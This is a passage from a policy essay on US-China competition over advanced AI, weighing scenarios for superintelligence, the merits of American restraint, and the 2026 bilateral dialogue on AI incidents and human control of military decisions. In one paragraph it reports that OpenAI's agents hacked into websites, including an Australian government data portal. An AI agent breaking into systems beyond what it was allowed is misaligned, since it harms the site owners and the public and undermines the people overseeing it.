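Sullivan now proposes a more flexible approach than he did in office. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. The possible answers combine into eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman want a plan for each.

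In the four worlds where AI levels off, the contest is mostly about innovation and whose systems other countries use. Lonergan and Jensen's programme of domestic investment would do fairly well there, though Sullivan and Feldman would also pay to spread American systems abroad. The table covers the four worlds where superintelligence is possible. Its last column, which assesses how American restraint would fare, is not from Sullivan and Feldman's essay.

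| Copying | China | What Sullivan and Feldman propose | American restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project, the tightest export controls, and possibly a fragile mutual restraint agreement | Very risky without an agreement |
| Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, win other countries' trust and slow down for safety | Safe until China starts racing |
| Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks using AI | Moderately risky, since leads are short |
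| Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or to block others | Safest, unless someone races in secret |

China's conduct so far fits the rows in which it is not racing. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that it would "flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. American policy can therefore move both countries from the second row to the first, where restraint is hardest. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge in general terms that policymakers help shape which future arrives.

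Because nobody knows which world is real, Sullivan and Feldman recommend testing each policy against the likeliest world and the worst ones, and identifying which choices the government could later reverse. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases are an easy choice by this standard because they are useful in every world. Slowing a training run is fairly easy to reverse, though the developer loses time. Selling advanced chips and publishing research are much harder to reverse. But strict controls can also have permanent effects, because China would keep the chip industry it built in response.

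### Whether a close balance leaves room for safety

Advocates of a large lead can reasonably reply that restraint might encourage recklessness by keeping the two countries level. A country whose rival is a few weeks behind will not want to stop and repair a dangerous system. Sullivan and Feldman agree that the United States could more comfortably slow down if nobody else were near superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

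But a lead only gives a government the chance to be careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would use part of its lead for safety. They note that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted every probationary federal employee for dismissal, including most of the government's staff working on AI and AI safety. A leading government may also prefer to extend its lead, especially if it thinks dominance will last forever.

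Waltz thought a world of two great powers was the most stable, because each watches the other closely and neither depends much on its allies. The Cold War partly supports this view. The Soviet and American arsenals often differed by thousands of warheads, but this mattered little once neither side could disarm the other. An AI balance would be more dangerous if a small lead could grow into a decisive one, since each government would then have to treat every sign of the other's progress as a possible emergency.

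A close balance becomes dangerous when governments believe that a few months could decide everything. Governments can make a rival's temporary lead less frightening with well-hidden nuclear forces, secure networks and quick vaccine production. Several writers want to steer AI towards uses that help defenders, although Rendall and colleagues caution that more research is needed on whether and how this is possible. Missile defence is a bad candidate, because a shield over America would make China's deterrent less reliable and so make an American lead more alarming.

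Restraint is easier to defend as a policy for the next few years than as a permanent one. It is reasonably safe while China is short of chips and does not seem to be racing, and while nuclear deterrence holds. If any of these conditions changed, restraint would need an agreement that Beijing also trusted.

### The US-China dialogue as a partial test

Trump and Xi made a small start on such an agreement in September 2026, when they met in Washington. Their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House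 also announced that both sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference is trivial, but it suggests caution about agreements that only one government describes.

The channel could be useful when AI does something nobody ordered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted there, thinks it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A direct line would let officials quickly deny intent, but an attacker would deny it too, so the caller would need proof, such as records of what the agents had done. The two governments also had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

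Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to what Rendall and colleagues propose. Test methods help a government find out whether its own systems are dangerous, and sharing them gives away less than sharing how to build a model.

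After the meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover every "major" military action, but nobody has defined "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in a VOA interview that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Even strict compliance would not prevent superiority, since a president could personally approve every step of a disarming strike.

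Neither government gave up anything it valued. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition and that limits on chips and remote access would remain (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In September his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. China announced no limits on its models or chip industry, and the September texts on AI provide for talks and alerts but not inspections.

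Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in the preview of the safety talks, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump approved the talks partly out of confidence that the United States is ahead. If so, American interest in limits might fade as China caught up, which is when the two countries would be evenly matched enough to police an agreement fairly.

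Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963 without limiting any weapons, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and Beijing have not yet had a comparable scare over AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could agree there on what counts as an AI incident, which would not require either side to give up any of its lead.
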